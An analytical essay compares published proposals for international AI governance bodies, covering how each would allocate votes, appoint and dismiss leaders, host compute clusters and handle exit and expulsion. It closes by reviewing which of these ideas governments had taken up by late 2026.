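The strongest objection to any shared AI project is that states won't hand a decisive technology to a body they don't control. Designers of such projects address it mainly through how they distribute votes.

Belfield accepts the objection. He considers three alternatives to US control: consensus, one vote per state, and the system of the International Monetary Fund, in which each country has some basic votes and gets more for paying more. He warns that all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks a project in which the US government makes the main decisions is more likely.

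Allies could object or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Belfield thinks these are enough to keep the project broadly acceptable to most allies, because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Korean memory. The argument is good for those three suppliers, but Canada and Denmark have much less to withhold. Belfield himself doubts that the East Asian allies could carry out a threat to leave while they rely on the United States for defence.

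The cost argument has weakened since he wrote. In 2024 he expected the leading clusters to become so expensive that a company would have to risk its survival to build one, which gave the United States a reason to want its allies' money. OpenAI has since leased a ten-gigawatt campus, twice the size of the cluster he imagined for 2030. If companies will pay for such sites, the United States has less need to share control.

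Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers the allies more on paper. Voting shares would match equity shares, and the United States would hold 52% of both. The paper argues that Intelsat is a good precedent, and the Manhattan Project and CERN poor ones, because AGI would mostly have commercial uses, as satellites did.

The United States' 52% of the votes is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping any one country from controlling superintelligence. Under a simple majority, it could pass anything alone. If important decisions needed two thirds, it would need another 14.7 points from the remaining 48, and its partners could stop it only if countries holding about 70% of the non-American votes refused together. Intelsat's founders guarded against the same problem by requiring support beyond Comsat's own votes.

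The protection would therefore have to come mostly from other measures. Forethought's plan would distribute control over the computing and the models' parameters so that the largest shareholder couldn't simply take them. This would also partly answer a reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, who objected that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading. Dividing the system among countries gives thieves more targets, but a thief who needs several parts would have to steal each one.

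Petropoulos and colleagues propose weighting votes partly by investment but don't specify a formula. Suppose five members pay 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the cost, and major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If votes were allocated entirely by investment, the largest payer could veto them. If half the votes were split equally and half by investment, the members would have 30%, 25%, 17.5%, 15% and 12.5%. The other four could then outvote the largest payer, which might reconsider paying 40%, so the formula could easily decide whether Germany or France joins.

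They also suggest an extra seat for the European Commission to break ties. This would help only on questions decided by simple majority, because a proposal that needs two thirds fails anyway if the votes are split evenly. For expansion and other strategic decisions, they would require a supermajority of the founding members as well as of all full members. This prevents newcomers from outvoting the founders, but it also gives a few founders a lasting power to block these decisions.

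In the draft agreement, the council starts with the United States and China, each with a veto over every decision. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that it can act quickly, and expect other powerful states to negotiate for membership. The two superpowers would also control other countries' research directly. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

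These vetoes make the agreement easier for the two superpowers to sign and nearly impossible to enforce against them. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons to an international authority, on condition that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues instead allow the veto. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese training run, the council could apparently not declare a violation without China's vote. The United States could still act alone, because the agreement lets any party sabotage, seize or bomb an illegal AI project as a last resort. Short of force, each state can impose ordinary sanctions on its own, but there is no shared procedure that both sides have agreed to obey.

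Hausenloy and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by starting with the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI. These countries would first ban large training runs at home, and a treaty would build on those bans. But the countries with the most to lose would then have to act before anything obliged their rivals to follow.

### Choosing and dismissing the head

Petropoulos and colleagues give the most power to a single person, an executive director who could overrule, appoint and dismiss the other four directors. The board of national representatives could replace the executive director, but the blueprint sets neither a term of office nor the majority needed for a dismissal. If dismissal took a two-thirds majority, the two largest payers in the five-member example could together keep an executive director whom the other three members wanted to remove.

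One of their rules requires members to approve each state's choice of representative by supermajority. It is presumably meant to keep out unsuitable people, but it would also let a minority block a newly elected government's choice. That country could then be paying hundreds of millions of euros a year without having a representative.

This proposal provides for continuity better than the others. An independent board would check that the laboratory keeps to its mission, and its members would propose their own successors, subject to the national representatives' approval. The board would also draft a plan naming in advance the events that trigger stricter oversight, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill. A new director or minister would inherit commitments written before the pressure started. But the executive director must also approve the plan, so a director who disliked it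 could block it.

Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training overnight if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council confirms it. This sensibly combines speed with control, and a compute consortium could use the same rule for emergency suspensions. Dismissing the head appears to need consensus, so either superpower could protect a head whom the other no longer trusted. When the head's term ended, either could also block every successor, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeal judges.

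### Where the machines would stand

Belfield wants the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. He argues for concentrating them because training across several countries is slower, more sites are harder to protect, and outsiders can more easily verify that a single site isn't hiding a training run. The allies would then have paid for a machine that they can't reach if relations with the United States worsen.

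Two other features of Belfield's plan protect allies better than the right to withdraw. The partners would fund one generation of chips at a time, deciding every year or two whether to pay for the next, so an unhappy ally would risk only its current stake. Belfield also considers sending finished models to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, as enrichment plants ship fuel to power stations. An ally with a copy at home would keep most of what it had paid for, at least until the next model made that copy obsolete. American officials worried about theft would have good reason to prefer his other option, in which allies use the model remotely.

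Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host because it is stable, technically capable and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Since November 2026, American export rules have required licences for advanced chips sent there, so a facility in Singapore would still need the US government's permission to open. Their fallback, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would reduce the power of any single host but be harder to keep secure.

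In Europe, the choice of host country is a likely cause of failure. Petropoulos and colleagues leave it open and suggest that countries hosting computing sites could pay more. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core sites than there are member states. Both ideas are sound, but they leave some governments paying for a machine in another country. Five German companies broke up in three weeks over where to host and who should lead.

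### Leaving and expulsion

Only Scher and colleagues wrote detailed exit terms. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording they take from arms control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must either send its AI clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the council approves, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it still faces sabotage or attack if it starts to build superintelligence.

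Such harsh terms make sense because, if one country could leave with its chips, others would expect it to race ahead and would leave too. But the terms are hardest on the country with the most chips. According to the Oxford-led memo, in October 2025 the United States had clusters equal to about 1,079,000 H100s and China had about 231,000, so by withdrawing, the United States would have given up more than four times as much computing power as China.

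In an online discussion of the draft, one reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked", asked which superpower would give a body power it could never take back, and wanted clearer sanctions. A co-author replied that treaty terms were outside the group's field and expressed little confidence in these ones, but mainly argued that the alternative would look worse. By the time anyone signed, some leaders would be seriously frightened of superintelligence. A country that stayed out would get no AI chips or would risk having others disrupt its work, while a member could keep running existing models.

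The reply works for most countries, which make no advanced chips and would gain access to them by joining. It is much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. Nobody could cut the United States off from chips, so only fear of superintelligence would keep it in the pool, and a new president might not share that fear.

The surrender clause also works only if the departing government complies. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches with which each superpower could permanently disable the other's clusters, or moving key sites to third countries. These would work without the leaver's consent, but they would also let each superpower destroy the other's AI industry in response to a false alarm,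 which is probably a worse danger than an orderly exit.

No other design includes a notice period, a list of remaining debts or a price for the departing member's share. Petropoulos and colleagues mention only that CERN's founders had to commit for at least seven years. A commitment of that length would bind members through at least one full replacement of the chips. They propose making their laboratory an EU joint undertaking. The obvious starting point would then be EuroHPC's statutes, which let a member leave after six months.

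A government could easily leave one of Bostrom's companies by selling its shares at a price set by the stock market. He presents this use of existing institutions as a strength, especially if AGI arrives too soon to set up new ones. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that property norms are well tested, unlike newly designed systems of governance.

Property norms are well tested in ordinary business but hold up much less well when a government thinks its security is at stake. The best example is Nexperia, the Dutch chip maker whose Chinese owner kept its shares in 2025 but lost its votes within about a week. Bostrom lists protection against expropriation as a goal of his model, but that would require the company's home government to bind itself, which is the commitment problem again. Shares also entitle a foreign government to part of the profits but not to computing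 time. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals from its best models, owning Anthropic stock would not have given them access.

Another objection is that companies put shareholders first, which is a poor principle for a technology that could endanger everyone. Bostrom's answer is to add stronger corporate governance and a government safety framework. How well that works would depend on the one government that writes the framework, and foreign shareholders can't vote in its elections.

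Expulsion gets even less attention than exit. Petropoulos and colleagues criticise existing international bodies for neglecting it, citing Russia's veto at the United Nations. They propose first suspending a member's votes, then restricting its access to sensitive technology, and expelling it only for a serious breach, such as passing technology to outsiders or deliberately obstructing the mission. Obstruction is a risky ground for expulsion because the majority might apply it to a member that repeatedly uses its right to vote against an expensive upgrade.

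The proposals don't specify whether an accused member can vote on its own expulsion. If it can, and expulsion needs two thirds of the votes, the other four members in the five-member example could easily remove the smallest payer but would all have to agree to remove the largest. A large member could therefore keep its place after conduct that would get a small one expelled.

Expelling a member from an agreement to halt AI development makes little sense, because it would free the member from the limits it had broken. That probably explains why Scher and colleagues prefer sanctions, extra monitoring and the removal of chips. Hausenloy and colleagues would likewise keep a member that breaks the rules in the treaty but cut off its supply of chips.

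### What governments had taken up by late 2026

None of the seven bodies existed in early December 2026. The European Union came closest to creating one, though it adopted CERN's name more than its structure. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources as CERN had done for physics, and in February 2025 the Commission compared its planned gigafactories to a CERN for AI.

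The gigafactories differ from the blueprint in almost every aspect of control. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted one public institution with its own research staff, governed by national representatives, with companies limited to advice. Private consortia will control the gigafactories, and governments will be customers with a few approval rights. The Commission has also begun a pilot of RAISE, a research programme set up as a virtual institute. It owns no machine but pools funding, data and computing for scientists who use AI.

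A different legal form would have made little difference to how long the gigafactories are taking. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking to a treaty organisation because EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, while treaties usually take years. But EuroHPC already existed when the Commission announced the gigafactories, and the first sites may still not run until the second half of 2028 because of the time taken by procurement, national budgets and grid connections.

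Treaties can also be quick. Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964 and launched their first satellite the following April. They left the permanent terms for later, which fits Forethought's preference for not locking in major decisions early. The drawback is that the other members then needed years to reduce Comsat's control.

The United States has moved closer to its allies only on supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, which Japan, South Korea and several other countries signed. The declaration does not set up a shared cluster or give anyone a vote on American AI. Six months later, the order against Anthropic shut out allied and rival nationals alike, which suggests that the kind of consultation Belfield describes was not yet routine in Washington.

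No government has adopted Bostrom's idea, but investment in AI developers has become international, as he proposed. State investment funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought stakes in leading American developers, and SpaceX and Anthropic both published prospectuses in 2026 to sell shares to the public. This investment has come without the government framework or the added safeguards against expropriation that he also proposed.

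Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like the MAGIC proposal or the draft agreement, and current public plans conflict with both. Both documents suggest limiting each training run to 10²⁴ operations. A gigafactory with 40,000 H100s, the minimum for the EU's large sites, would reach that limit in about seven hours at full theoretical speed.
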